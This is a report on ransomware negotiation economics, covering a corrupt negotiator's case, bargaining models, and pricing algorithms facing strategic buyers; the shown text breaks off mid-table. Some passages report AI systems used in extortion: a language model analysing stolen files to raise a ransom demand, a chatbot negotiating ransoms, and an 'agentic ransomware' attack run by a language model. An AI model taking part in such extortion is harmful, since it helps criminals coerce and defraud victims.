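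The charge was conspiracy to interfere with commerce by extortion, which carries up to 20 years in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Florida Man Working as a Ransomware Negotiator Pleads Guilty*. In July 2026, a judge sentenced Martino to 70 months. Martin and Goldberg had each received 48 months. The Justice Department's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced* reports that the authorities had seized $10 million of Martino's assets by the time of his sentencing, and that the court had set a hearing for 17 September to decide how much he must repay.

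### Reading the stolen files

Crews can search stolen files for an insurance policy without an insider's advice, but there are often hundreds of thousands of files, and few crews have the time or the English to read them. Most base their demands on business databases such as Crunchbase and ZoomInfo, according to GuidePoint Security's *GRIT Q2 2026 Ransomware and Cyber Threat Insights* (2026). These databases help a crew estimate what a company can afford, but are much less useful for estimating what the stolen data is worth to the company.

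FulcrumSec, a group that steals data without encrypting anything, appears to use a language model to analyse what it steals. In one negotiation, it sent the victim step-by-step instructions for linking customers' names to their bank accounts, driving licences and loan histories across several databases. It then used what it had found to justify its price. GuidePoint Security inferred that the group had used a language model because the databases were too complicated for people of the group's known ability to untangle in the time available, but it did not identify the model.

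*Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations* (Uren, 2026) describes another case from June 2026. FulcrumSec demanded $25 million from the drug company Novo Nordisk, saying it had stolen 700,717 files, including files on five undisclosed drug programmes. The group said that a team of AI agents had analysed some of the material and that the data could save a competitor three to five years of work. An extortionist has reason to exaggerate that estimate, but a victim must now answer a detailed argument about its own files.

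If language models did the reading for a quarter of the cost, a crew could make considerably more accurate estimates for the same money. In the model by Ryan and colleagues, a crew whose estimates mostly fell within a factor of 1.65 of the truth would then get them within a factor of about 1.22.

It is still unclear whether this has raised payments. GuidePoint Security thinks the analysis gave FulcrumSec a firm position that it had little reason to leave, but has not compared payments by FulcrumSec's victims with payments by other groups' victims.

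In GuidePoint Security's other example, DragonForce, an established ransomware group, tells victims that it has lawyers on staff who understand the victims' legal exposure. GuidePoint Security believes the supposed lawyers are a language model. The claim may frighten a victim into paying more, but the group learns nothing from it about the victim's limit.

### Chatbots and an attack that nobody could pay off

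Other gangs use AI to negotiate. In June 2025, a criminal advertised a new ransomware service called GLOBAL GROUP, whose victims met a chatbot when they opened the negotiation page. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Group Uses AI Chatbot to Intensify Pressure on Victims*, researchers at Picus Security describe transcripts with demands of around $1 million and escalating threats to publish data. The gang's affiliates could watch the chat, set deadlines and step in. Picus thought the main benefit was that negotiations could continue in any language or time zone without an operator. ISACA's *AI-Driven Ransomware Fuels Rise in New Cyberthreat Groups* lists the service as defunct.

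According to Urosevic's *Cybercriminals turn to AI to negotiate ransomware payments*, Paul Caiazzo of the security company Quorum Cyber has encountered similar bots. They pose as people and collect information from the victim, and a human takes over when the ransom reaches a certain figure or the talks drag on. It is unclear how common this is. In Axios' *AI ransomware attacks are coming* (2025), Rafe Pilling of Sophos called the use of AI by ransomware gangs the "exception, and not the norm". According to DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S-RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026), the consultancy S-RM noticed that established groups wrote more polished and persuasive messages in 2025, which it thought was probably due to language models.

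In July 2026, the security company Sysdig reported what it considered the first case of "agentic ransomware", an extortion that a language model had carried out from start to finish. It named the operator JADEPUFFER. The program locked the victim's files with a random key that it never stored or sent to anyone, so payment could not have recovered them and there was nothing to negotiate. The ransom note gave a Bitcoin address that often appears online as an example. ITPro's *It's a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading* quotes a Sysdig researcher who thought the address might be a hallucination. SecurityBuzz's *Inside the Extortion Operation With No One Behind the Keyboard* points out that it also belongs to a working wallet with many past transactions. It is just possible that the attacker controlled that wallet, but JADEPUFFER most likely could not have collected a ransom.

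None of these cases is evidence that a gang's AI uses data from many negotiations to adjust its concessions. GLOBAL GROUP automated conversations, and FulcrumSec analysed the files of the victim it was dealing with. Caiazzo's bots follow thresholds that somebody could have set by hand. Chatbots would make such learning easier because they record every negotiation in the same format, but the published reports do not describe a gang using those records to change its demands or discounts.

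So far, observers have seen only people doing the learning. Allan Liska, an analyst at the security company Recorded Future, says in Axios' *Ransomware gangs experiment with AI* (2025) that some groups wait to see how others use AI and then copy what works. LockBit's 2023 rules come closer to learning from past deals than anything reported about AI.

In *Beyond the Hype* (2026), published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl find little evidence that AI has changed how extortion works. They argue that ransomware gangs change their methods when their income falls, and rarely because a new technology has appeared. The gangs' main advances were in business methods, such as attacking organisations instead of individuals and setting the demand to suit the victim. Lyne and MacColl note that a human directed JADEPUFFER's choice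 of targets and oversaw its attacks. They expect AI's first real effect to come from better use of stolen data. If FulcrumSec's approach pays, specialists might offer it as a service to other gangs. Such a specialist would see many victims' files and could pool what it learned.

Payment records partly support the sceptics. GuidePoint Security counted 659 victims on the leak site of Qilin, the most active group, in the first half of 2026, about twice as many as a year earlier. Yet the number of payments it could identify fell from 65 to 43, and their total fell from $26.8 million to $19.9 million. These figures do not give a true payment rate, because leak sites mostly list victims who refused to pay, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that the gang gets better at pricing as it gains experience. GuidePoint Security attributes the decline to many attacks now failing to destroy the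 victim's backups.

The same records cast doubt on another of RUSI's arguments, that gangs have no shortage of victims. Akira's takings fell from over $42 million to $8.7 million over the same period, and GuidePoint Security attributes much of the fall to Akira lacking another widespread software flaw like the one it exploited in 2025.

### What a known limit is worth

Suppose a crew does learn a victim's limit, from an insider or from the files. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Ransomware Negotiation*, model what happens next. The crew and the firm take turns to make offers, with the crew going first, and each round takes a fixed time. The firm loses money in every round it spends without its files, and those losses are gone whether or not it later pays. The key is therefore worth less to the firm as time passes:

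v(n) = v − (losses during the first n rounds)

where v is everything the firm would lose if it never got the key. The firm's reservation price in round n is either v(n) or the most it can pay, whichever is lower. For the case of known limits, Zhang and colleagues assume that the firm can infer the crew's lowest price from the gang's earlier cases, and that the crew can estimate the firm's losses from published accounts or stolen files.

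Take the firm with the $900,000 limit from the earlier example, and say it loses $50,000 a round. The crew will accept no less than $200,000. After 14 rounds, the key will be worth only $200,000 to the firm and there will be nothing left to share, so round 13 is the last chance for a deal that benefits anyone. Both sides can work backwards from there:

- In round 13, the key is worth $250,000, and the crew demands all of it.
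- In round 12, the firm offers $250,000. The crew accepts, because it cannot get more by waiting.
- In round 11, the crew can demand $300,000. If the firm refused, it would lose another $50,000 before settling at $250,000.
- Each earlier demand by the crew is $50,000 higher, which brings its opening demand to $550,000.

The firm pays $550,000 at once, because holding out would gain it nothing. A firm that loses money at the same rate but has a $700,000 limit pays $450,000. In this example, the price rises by 50 cents for every extra dollar the crew knows the firm can pay. The formula in *Economic Analysis of Ransomware* gave higher prices because it assumed that delay hurt the firm more than the crew.

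The result also depends on the lowest ransom the crew would accept. If that were $400,000, the last useful round would come sooner and the crew's opening demand would be $650,000. A crew therefore gains if victims believe it would rather get nothing than take a small ransom, and it helps victims to know what the crew has actually accepted in the past.

When the limit is private, the crew cannot make this calculation. If it mistakes the richer firm for one with a $700,000 limit, the firm pays $450,000 and saves $100,000. But the crew may be convinced only after more refusals, and two extra rounds would cost the firm that $100,000, so secrecy is worth most to a firm that can afford to wait.

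Zhang and colleagues suggest that a victim in this situation could accept any opening demand of up to half its total loss. If the crew asks for more, the victim randomly offers either a low figure or the full amount the key is still worth to it. A crew that rejects the full amount gets nothing, because the victim cannot go higher. Since the crew cannot tell which kind of offer it has received, it has a reason to accept either.

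### A price calculated from two hidden limits

Zhang and colleagues turn this strategy into a computer program. Each side enters its limit, and the program returns a price or reports that no deal is possible. The two sides run it jointly using *garbled circuits*, a cryptographic technique in which one computer scrambles a calculation and the other performs it without being able to read the inputs. Neither side sees the other's limit or has to trust a go-between. In tests on one laptop, the calculation took less than 0.053 seconds.

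The program uses two numbers that the parties agree on beforehand. With probability p, it makes the crew a low offer, which is a fraction q of the firm's limit. Otherwise it offers the firm's whole limit. If the low offer is below the crew's lowest price but the firm's limit is not, the program makes a second random choice. With probability q, the firm pays its whole limit, and otherwise it gets the key for nothing. The two numbers must satisfy

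p × (1 − q) = 1/2

which makes the average payment half of the firm's limit whenever a deal is possible. The table shows the results for a firm with a $900,000 limit when p is 5/6 and q is 0.4.

| Program's first offer | Chance | Crew's lowest price is $200,000 | Crew's lowest price is $400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $360,000 | 5/6 | Firm pays $360,000 | Firm pays $900,000 (40% of the time) or nothing (60%) |
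| $900,000 | 1/6 | Firm pays $900,000 | Firm pays $900,000 |
| Average payment | | $450,000 | $450,000 |

Zhang and colleagues argue that each side does best by entering its true limit, but the crew does not. If its lowest price is $500,000 and it enters that figure, it gets $450,000 on average from this firm, $50,000 below its lowest price. It would do better to enter $1 million, because it would then make a deal only when half the firm's limit is at least $500,000. If crews double their figures in this way, a firm whose limit is less than twice the crew's lowest price can never get a deal. Zhang and colleagues criticise other researchers' earlier scheme for the same failing. The firm still does best by entering its true limit, as long as the crew's lowest price is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some maximum.

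When the crew's lowest price is $400,000, the firm is supposed to get the key for nothing half the time, but the crew can refuse to hand it over. Zhang and colleagues propose that a program on a blockchain hold the ransom until the crew supplies a working key. That protects a firm that pays, but when the price is zero, the crew's only reason to supply the key is concern for its reputation.

The procedure also reveals more about the limit than it first appears to. Both sides know q, so a crew that receives $360,000 knows that the firm's limit was either $360,000 or $900,000, and it may be able to tell which from the firm's revenue. If the crew has also stolen data, it then knows how much more it could demand. A gang that used the procedure with a hundred victims would learn more about victims' limits than it could from a hundred ordinary chats.

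Finally, the limit has to be secret before the procedure starts, because cryptography cannot protect a limit that a negotiator like Martino has already leaked. If a crew had heard from an insider that the firm could pay $900,000, it would not agree to a procedure worth $450,000 on average when it could demand $550,000 in the chat.

### Who should know the limit

Monitoring Martino more closely would probably not have exposed him. His clients could read the official chat, where he seemed to be arguing hard on their behalf. In a statement printed in CyberScoop's *Former DigitalMint ransomware negotiator who duped clients sentenced to 70 months*, DigitalMint said it had run background checks and that Martino had hidden his conduct through separate channels. It fired him in April 2025, when the Justice Department told it about the investigation. The five clients had left their negotiations to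 a trained professional, as GuidePoint Security advises victims to do.

It is safer to tell the negotiator less. Only one or two people at the firm, its lawyer and the insurer need to know the limit. The negotiator needs only the next offer and permission to make it, although a negotiator who doesn't know the limit is less able to advise the client on when to stop. Releasing the money in steps is not enough. The hospitality company's insurer was already doing that, and Martino could still tell the crew that the client wanted to pay more. The people who set the offers should therefore settle their disagreements where the negotiator can't hear them.

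A firm also has to keep its limit out of files that an extortionist could steal. An insurance policy, a response plan with a payment ceiling or an email to the board about what the firm could afford can each reveal it. The firm can store these documents where an intruder on its network cannot reach them, and discuss offers by phone or through new accounts once an attack has begun. It cannot hide the value of stolen customer records in this way, and can only reduce that value beforehand by holding fewer records.

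If a firm's insurance policy has already leaked, claiming that it can't pay is unlikely to work, but it can still argue that the key isn't worth the price. In the model by Zhang and colleagues, the reservation price is the lower of what the firm can pay and what the key is worth to it, and insurance raises only what the firm can pay. A firm with $20 million of cover that can rebuild its systems for $2 million still has a limit of $2 million, and it can say so openly and offer evidence. A firm that depends on the key, as the hospitality company did, can't make this argument, so a leak harms it most.

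A leak can also harm people outside the negotiation. BlackCat's operators learned from Martino that one insurer approved small amounts first and could be pushed higher, and they could have used that against the insurer's other clients. Unlike the insurer, the hospitality company had little reason to worry about those clients.

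## A pricing algorithm facing new buyers and returning buyers

The hospitality company's indifference to later victims is easiest to study in a simpler form of bargaining where a seller names a price and the buyer accepts or refuses. The seller's concession policy is then just its rule for choosing the next price after seeing how earlier buyers answered. Online advertising often works like this. Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013) point out in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* that a fair share of auctions for advertising space attract only one bidder. In those auctions, the seller's minimum price decides the whole sale.

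### A new buyer every time

The computer scientists Robert Kleinberg and Thomson Leighton opened this line of research in 2003 with *The Value of Knowing a Demand Curve*. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Test of Time 2003 Award*, which honours the paper, they considered a seller with unlimited copies of something, such as a song, and a stream of buyers who each want at most one. They measured the seller's regret against the best single price.

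In this setting, buyers answer truthfully because the price is already set when they arrive, and refusing it can lower only the prices that other people see later. A buyer willing to pay up to $100 who is offered a price of $90 is $10 better off accepting. This holds as long as the seller sets its price from other buyers' answers. If the seller used this buyer's own shopping history, the buyer would have a reason to change that history.

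Suppose half of all buyers will pay at most $100 and the other half at most $40, copies cost the seller nothing, and the seller is choosing between prices of $90 and $40. At $90, it sells to half the buyers and earns an average of $45 per buyer. At $40, it sells to everyone and earns $40 per buyer. A small sample can easily hide this $5 difference, because each buyer offered the $90 price brings in either $90 or nothing. If the seller tried $90 on 20 buyers, there would be a one in four chance of eight sales or fewer, which would make $90 look worse than $40. With 324 buyers, the chance of being misled is about one in forty.

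More generally, if one price earns d dollars more per buyer than the other, the seller needs roughly 8,100/d² buyers to be that sure which is better. It may lose d dollars on each of them, or roughly 8,100/d in total. This possible loss grows as d shrinks, until the seller runs out of buyers. With T buyers, it cannot lose more than d × T. The two amounts are equal when d is 90/√T, which makes the possible loss 90√T.

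| Buyers | Hardest gap to detect, per buyer | Worst total loss | Worst loss per buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $9 | $900 | $9 |
| 10,000 | $0.90 | $9,000 | $0.90 |
| 1,000,000 | $0.09 | $90,000 | $0.09 |

Kleinberg and Leighton proved a general version of this. *Dynamic Pricing with Finitely Many Unknown Valuations* (2018) restates their result that no algorithm can make total regret grow more slowly than √T when buyers' limits come at random from a fixed distribution. Kleinberg and Leighton's algorithm comes close, with regret of order √(T log T), under some conditions on how demand falls as the price rises.

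The seller's total loss keeps growing, and it takes four times as many buyers to halve the loss per buyer. In the table, going from 100 buyers to 10,000 cuts the loss by up to $8.10 per buyer, and going from 10,000 to a million cuts it by 81 cents. A seller with a clear gap between its prices, like the $5 in the example, has learned nearly everything useful after a few hundred buyers. If buyers' limits follow no stable pattern, Kleinberg and Leighton's guarantee weakens to a regret of the order of T to the power of two-thirds.

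It is far cheaper if all buyers share one limit, because the seller can then search for it. Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2014), in *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, describe Kleinberg and Leighton's method. Suppose the common limit is $73 and no price can exceed $100:

- The seller raises its price in steps of $50. Buyers accept $50 and refuse $100.
- It goes back to $50 and uses steps of $25. The next buyer refuses $75.
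- It goes back to $50 and uses steps of $6.25. Buyers accept $56.25, $62.50 and $68.75 and refuse $75.
- It goes back to $68.75 and uses steps of 39 cents. Buyers accept everything up to $72.66 and refuse $73.05.

After four refusals, the seller knows the limit to within 39 cents. After each refusal it squares the step, as a fraction of $100, so it needs only six stages for a million buyers. In each stage it loses one sale and gives small discounts totaling at most $100. The total loss is about $1,000 on sales of $73 million.

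### One refusal in nine

Buyers as a group could gain a great deal by refusing the $90 price, although no buyer can gain by refusing it alone. If a fraction x of the high-limit buyers refuse it, the seller earns $45 × (1 − x) per buyer at that price, which is less than $40 once x is more than one ninth.

Suppose the seller tries $90 on 1,800 buyers, of whom 900 have the high limit. If 101 of those 900 refuse, the seller takes $71,910 from 799 sales, which is less than the $72,000 it expects from charging everybody $40. By refusing, the 101 buyers give up $10 each, or $1,010 in total. If the seller then charges the next 10,000 buyers $40 instead of $90, the 5,000 with high limits save $50 each, or $250,000 in total. The seller's income falls by only $50,000, because it now also sells to the 5,000 buyers with the $40 limit.

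Each buyer who refuses gives up $10, and the benefit goes entirely to strangers. Most refusals don't help those strangers either, because one more matters only when the count is already close to 101, and no buyer can see the count. A refusal has the same effect on the seller's records whether the buyer refuses by agreement, on principle, or out of annoyance at the price.

Keeping the price low would cost the buyers less than lowering it. A sensible algorithm still tries $90 now and then in case demand has changed. If it does so with one buyer in a hundred, it will offer $90 to about 50 high-limit buyers in the next 10,000, and six of them would have to refuse to keep the price low, at a total cost of $60. It is difficult to get any buyer to refuse, which is why ransom insurers, who see many victims, matter later in this report.

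### A buyer that comes back

An advertiser may buy thousands of advertising slots a day from the same seller, so its refusals lower the prices it will pay later. Amin and colleagues show how this affects a no-regret algorithm. If an advertiser willing to pay up to $50 a slot accepts only prices under $5, an algorithm such as EXP3 sells nothing at higher prices and settles just under $5. By the ordinary measure it has almost no regret, because no fixed price would have earned more given the advertiser's responses. Algorithms with lower regret settle on the low price sooner.

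Amin and colleagues therefore proposed strategic regret as the measure of a seller's performance:

strategic regret = T × p* × (chance that the buyer's limit is at least p*) − actual revenue

where T is the number of rounds and p* the best fixed price to charge a truthful buyer. Against the advertiser that holds out for $5, the strategic regret is more than $45 a round. The behaviour is not just a theoretical worry. Amin and colleagues cite evidence that bidders for search advertising bid strategically and that this reduced the seller's income.

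A buyer who holds out gives up good purchases now in return for cheaper ones later, so holding out suits a patient buyer. Advertisers are often impatient. A slot shown to somebody who has just looked at a product is worth much more than the same slot a month later, and an advertisement for a film is almost worthless once the film has left the cinemas. Amin and colleagues represent impatience by a discount factor γ, so that a gain in the next round is worth γ times the same gain now. The sum of the weights 1, γ, γ² and so on is the buyer's *horizon*, roughly the number of rounds it cares about. The horizon is one round for a one-time buyer, 10 when γ is 0.9, and 100 when γ is 0.99.

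The Monotone algorithm is designed for a buyer whose limit never changes. It starts at the highest possible price, cuts the price by a fixed percentage after every refusal, and keeps it the same after an acceptance. The percentage depends on the number of rounds. For 10,000 rounds, it is about 1%.

Suppose the opening price is $100 and the advertiser's limit is $50. At a price p, refusing costs the advertiser 50 − p in this round and takes about 1% off the price in every later round. If γ is 0.99, the later savings are worth 99 times a single saving, or about 0.98p. The advertiser therefore refuses until the price drops to about $25, where 50 − p reaches 0.98p, and accepts every time after that.

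| Advertiser's γ | Horizon in rounds | Refusals | Price it accepts | Seller's revenue | Lost, out of $500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 70 | $49.83 | $495,000 | 1% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 79 | $45.56 | $452,000 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 139 | $25.08 | $247,000 | 51% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 310 | $4.57 | $44,000 | 91% |

The advertiser has the same limit in every row, and only the time it is willing to wait changes. Amin and colleagues prove that Monotone's strategic regret grows no faster than the horizon times √T. This guarantee holds even if the seller does not know the buyer's patience, but it is useful only if the horizon is well below √T, which is 100 in this example.

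An advertiser's limit can also change from slot to slot. An algorithm called Phased is designed for that case and works in phases that double in length. In each phase, the seller tries every price on a list for a set number of rounds, then charges the best one for the rest of the phase. After the test rounds, the buyer has no reason to lie because its answers don't affect anything later. It may lie during the test rounds, so the seller makes them longer than accuracy requires so that a buyer who lies gives up more purchases.

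### The limit on what a seller can learn

Amin and colleagues prove that for any pricing algorithm, there is some buyer against whom the seller's strategic regret is at least one twelfth of the buyer's discounted horizon, measured in multiples of the top price. If that buyer doesn't discount the future at all, the horizon equals the number of rounds, so the seller loses an average of at least a twelfth of the top price per round, however many rounds there are.

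The proof turns the repeated sale into a one-off sale. For a buyer with a given limit, it picks one round at random from all the rounds that buyer would experience, favouring early rounds as much as the buyer does. In this single sale, the buyer chooses its outcome by acting as if it had a particular limit. A seller in a one-off sale must lose revenue on some buyers, because a price low enough for buyers with low limits is lower than the others would pay. Repeating the sale with a patient buyer doesn't let the seller avoid this loss.

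A seller that chose its prices at random would get truthful answers, because the buyer's answers couldn't affect later prices. The seller would soon know the buyer's limit accurately. But if it started using that limit to set prices, it would lose the benefit, because a buyer that expected this would have answered differently.

### Charging for a refusal

For a buyer with a horizon of 100 rounds and a top price of $100, the lower bound on the seller's loss is $833, but Monotone lost about $253,000 to the same buyer in the example. Mohri and Muñoz Medina explain why both cautious and bold sellers do badly.

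A bold seller might use binary search, halving the range of possible limits after each answer. An advertiser with a limit of $100 could then refuse the opening price of $50 and never see a price above $50 again. A cautious seller might instead only lower its price. If the cuts are small, it spends many rounds on prices that nobody would accept, and if they are large, it drops too far below the limit and can't go back up. Mohri and Muñoz Medina prove that every algorithm that only lowers its price has a strategic regret that grows at least as fast as √T, even against an honest buyer.

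They use Kleinberg and Leighton's fast search but repeat a refused price for r rounds before lowering it. A buyer that refuses a price below its limit must then go without the item for r rounds to get a lower price, and an impatient buyer cares little about gains that far off. With γ at 0.9 and r at 80, their formula implies that the buyer refuses a price below its limit only if the difference is less than about 21 cents.

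The repeated prices cost the seller sales as well, so the method is not always much better. For the advertiser with the $50 limit, their bounds imply these results:

| Advertiser's γ | Rounds | Lost under Monotone | Most the seller can lose with repeated prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10,000 | 10% | 4.5% |
| 0.99 | 10,000 | 51% | 46% |
| 0.99 | 1,000,000 | 9% | 0.8% |

Against the more patient buyer, the seller needs to repeat a refused price more than 800 times, which uses up much of a 10,000-round relationship. The seller also needs a rough idea of how patient the buyer is to choose r, the number of repeats. In Mohri and Muñoz Medina's simulations, however, a simple rule that ignored the buyer's patience did far better than Monotone.

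Later work has removed most of the remaining dependence on the number of rounds, T. In *Reserve Pricing in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Strategic Bidders*, Drutsa (2019) reports that for a buyer with any fixed degree of impatience, the best algorithms now have regret that grows only as log log T, the same rate as when one-time buyers all share one limit. Drutsa extends this result to several returning bidders. In each round, the seller sets a price that no bidder would accept for all but one of them, and so learns only about the remaining bidder.

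Zuo (2026), in *The Power of Menus in Dynamic Pricing*, removes the dependence entirely by offering the buyer two options. Suppose the seller knows that an advertiser's limit for a block of slots is between $40 and $60. It offers 80% of the block for $32, or the whole block for $42. An advertiser with a limit of $55 gains $12 from the smaller option and $13 from the larger one, so it takes the whole block. One with a limit of $45 gains $4 from the smaller option and $3 from the larger one, so it takes the 80%. The seller learns from the choice whether the limit is above $50. If the seller had asked for $50 instead, the advertiser with the $45 limit would have refused and the seller would have earned nothing.

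The seller then repeats the question for a narrower range, keeping each pair of options on offer long enough that the buyer gains nothing by misleading the seller. Zuo proves that the total loss is proportional to the buyer's horizon, and that no menu can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For a given degree of patience, the bound on the seller's loss is therefore the same whether it meets the buyer ten thousand times or a million times.

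### When the seller cannot keep a promise

These guarantees require the seller to announce its algorithm and stick to it. The seller will be tempted to abandon it. Once the seller learns that a buyer can pay $50, it profits by charging that buyer $50 from then on, which causes the ratchet effect.

Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, describe a regulator that pays a firm to carry out a project twice, without knowing how efficient the firm is. If the firm keeps costs low the first time, the regulator will expect the same or better the second time. They mention garment workers at Levi's who hid finished clothes to avoid looking too productive.

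They prove that no payment scheme for the first project can make every type of firm reveal its efficiency. A firm that reveals everything makes no profit on the second project. If it instead pretends to be less efficient by a small amount d, it loses only about d² in the first period, because its original choice was already the best available. Its second-period gain is proportional to d. If d is 0.01, the firm gives up about 0.0001 and gains about 0.01, so a small enough pretence is always profitable. The regulator would do best to promise to offer the same scheme twice, whatever it learns, but in the model it can't make that promise. Governments often can't either, since the next administration may change the terms.

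Hart and Tirole (1988), in *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics*, analyse the same problem between a seller and a returning buyer, where each purchase reveals something about the buyer's limit. Patel, Pountourakis and Taggart (2025), in *Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication*, calculate how much the problem costs the seller in a case with two meetings. In that case, the buyer's limit is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100 and is the same both times, and neither side discounts the second meeting.

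| Seller | Buyer | First price | Second price after a purchase | Second price after a refusal | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remembers the buyer | Thinks only of today | $57 | $57 | $29 | $57 |
| Keeps one price | Either kind | $50 | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Remembers the buyer | Plans ahead | $30 | $60 | $30 | $45 |

In the last row, a buyer with a limit of $60 that accepts at the first meeting gains $30 then and nothing at the second, because the price rises to $60. If it refuses, it gains nothing at the first meeting and $30 at the second. Buyers with lower limits do better by refusing, even those with limits well above $30, so the seller sells to only 40% of buyers at the first meeting despite the low price. The seller would earn $5 more per buyer if it could not recognise returning buyers. *Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Repeated Sales* (2014) credits Baron and Besanko with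 the earlier, general result that a seller can't earn more by leaving its later prices open than by committing to them.

Patel and colleagues find that when most buyers plan ahead, having a few short-sighted buyers lowers the seller's revenue. Revenue is lowest, just under $44, when about 63% of buyers plan ahead. A planner's bluff is easier to believe in this mix because a refusal could come from a short-sighted buyer whose limit is truly low.

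Over a long relationship, by contrast, earlier work predicts that if all buyers plan ahead and are patient enough, the seller will learn nothing and may end up giving the product away every day. Patel and colleagues show that this outcome disappears once some buyers are short-sighted. There are then plausible outcomes in which the seller earns a fair fraction of what it could earn by committing to its prices, even if very few buyers are short-sighted. The expected number of meetings therefore matters as much as the buyers' sophistication.

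### Many returning buyers in one pool

Most sellers face something between a stream of strangers and a single returning buyer, because they pool the answers of many customers, some of whom come back.

The example with prices of $90 and $40 shows roughly how large a buyer must be to affect the price. Suppose one company makes a fifth of all high-limit purchases. If it refuses $90 whenever the seller tests that price, the seller's revenue at $90 falls to $36 per buyer, and the seller switches to $40. In a test with 1,000 buyers, the company gives up about 100 purchases that would each have gained it $10. It recovers that $1,000 by saving $50 on each of its next 20 purchases. If the company made 1% of high-limit purchases, its refusals would lower revenue only to $44.55 per buyer, so the price would stay at $90 and the company would gain nothing by refusing.

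Small buyers can have more influence when they submit bids, because the seller learns more from a bid than from a yes or no. Huang, Liu and Wang (2018), in *Learning Optimal Reserve Price against Non-myopic Bidders*, describe a seller who starts at half the top price and then sets each day's price to the one that would have earned the most from all earlier bids. A bidder with a limit of $30 who meets a price of $50 won't win the item, so it loses nothing by bidding $1. A bidder with a limit of $90 can bid $50 and pay the same as if it had been truthful. Each of these low bids pulls later prices down, and the seller's price may end up close to zero.

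Huang and colleagues make lying expensive for bidders and limit how much a lie can change later prices. On a few days, chosen at random, the seller replaces its usual price with a random one. Suppose it does this 10% of the time, with every price up to $100 equally likely. A bidder with a limit of $80 who bids $20 then misses a good purchase whenever the random price falls between $20 and $80, which costs it $1.80 a day on average. Bidding $78 costs it only a fifth of a cent a day. If one bid could lower later prices by a tenth of a cent on average, and the bidder expected to return 50 times, it could gain at most 5 cents from lying, so it would understate its limit by no more than $10.

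Limiting a bid's effect is hard because even a tiny change in price can lead later bidders to bid differently, and their bids change the price again. This can happen even with standard algorithms such as multiplicative weights, which barely react to any one bid. Huang and colleagues deal with this by adding carefully chosen random noise to the seller's running totals, a technique from research on data privacy.

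Their guarantee holds if no bidder takes part in a constant share of the rounds, or if bidders are impatient. Total regret then grows roughly as T to the power of three-quarters, where T is the number of rounds. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, a seller who wants to keep its loss to 5% of the top price per round needs about 160,000 rounds, compared with about 400 under the square-root rule for one-time buyers. The pooled learner's average regret still approaches zero, but more slowly, because some of its customers may be planning ahead.

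The guarantee also assumes that bidders don't see what happens in rounds they sit out. Recovery companies violate this assumption when they compare ransoms across a gang's victims, as LockBit complained they did.

Large buyers are common in the markets that inspired this research. Most companies that advertise online bid through intermediaries, which enter the same seller's auctions billions of times a day. Nedelec and colleagues write that the information advantage eBay has over its buyers is "almost reversed" on an advertising exchange. A small advertiser that could never move the price alone may do so through an intermediary, because the seller learns from a handful of bidders that each supply a large share of its data.

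## Steering an opponent that uses a no-regret algorithm

An advertising intermediary can plan its answers around how the seller learns, as the buyer in Amin and colleagues' example does by accepting only tiny prices. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, study this kind of planning in any repeated two-player game with a finite number of choices. One player, the learner, uses a no-regret algorithm, and the other, the optimizer, knows both players' payoffs.

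### Committing to refuse

Suppose a restaurant buys a crate of fish every morning from a wholesaler whose software sets the asking price at either $80 or $60. The crate is worth $90 to the restaurant and costs the wholesaler $20.

| Restaurant's policy | Wholesaler asks $80 | Wholesaler asks $60 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept either price | Restaurant gains $10, wholesaler $60 | Restaurant gains $30, wholesaler $40 |
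| Accept only $60 | Both gain nothing | Restaurant gains $30, wholesaler $40 |

On any single morning, the restaurant does at least as well by accepting either price as by refusing it, so a wholesaler that expects a sensible buyer asks $80. But if the restaurant could commit to refusing more than a third of the $80 offers, asking $80 would earn the wholesaler less on average than the $40 it would earn by asking $60. The wholesaler would then ask $60, and the restaurant would gain $30 a morning, which is its Stackelberg value.

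Few buyers can make such a binding promise, but against a no-regret algorithm they don't need to. If the buyer keeps doing the same thing, the algorithm finds the best reply. Each time the software asks $80 and the restaurant refuses, the software earns $40 less than it would have at $60, which adds $40 to its regret. Multiplicative weights, with the usual tuning, keeps total regret over 100 mornings below about $353. The software can therefore ask $80 on about nine mornings at most, and the restaurant averages at least $27 a morning. Over 10,000 mornings, the same calculation gives an average of at least $29.70.

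Deng and colleagues prove more generally that, by repeating one strategy, the optimizer can get as close as it likes to its Stackelberg value per round, whichever no-regret algorithm the learner uses. Their proof requires each of the learner's choices to be the best reply to some strategy of the optimizer. The optimizer must also move its strategy slightly past the point where the learner is indifferent, and the size of that move affects how quickly the learner responds as intended. If the restaurant refused only 40% of the $80 offers, the wholesaler would earn an average of $36 by asking $80, instead of $40. Because that difference is small, the no-regret guarantee would allow the software to ask $80 on 88 of the first 100 mornings.

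### Earning more than the Stackelberg value

An optimizer that changes its strategy partway through can sometimes do much better. Deng and colleagues show this with the game below, where the optimizer chooses Top or Bottom and the learner chooses Left, Mid or Right. Each cell lists the optimizer's payoff first. The 0.1 stands for a small bonus that shrinks towards zero as the series gets longer.

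| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer would like to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, which gives it a payoff of 2. But against any fixed strategy that plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Mid, which gives the optimizer −2. If the optimizer plays Bottom half the time or less, no reply gives it more than 0 on average. Its Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

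Now suppose the learner always plays the choice that would have earned the most so far, and the optimizer plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500.

| After round | Left's record | Mid's record | Right's record | Learner's next choice | Optimizer's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
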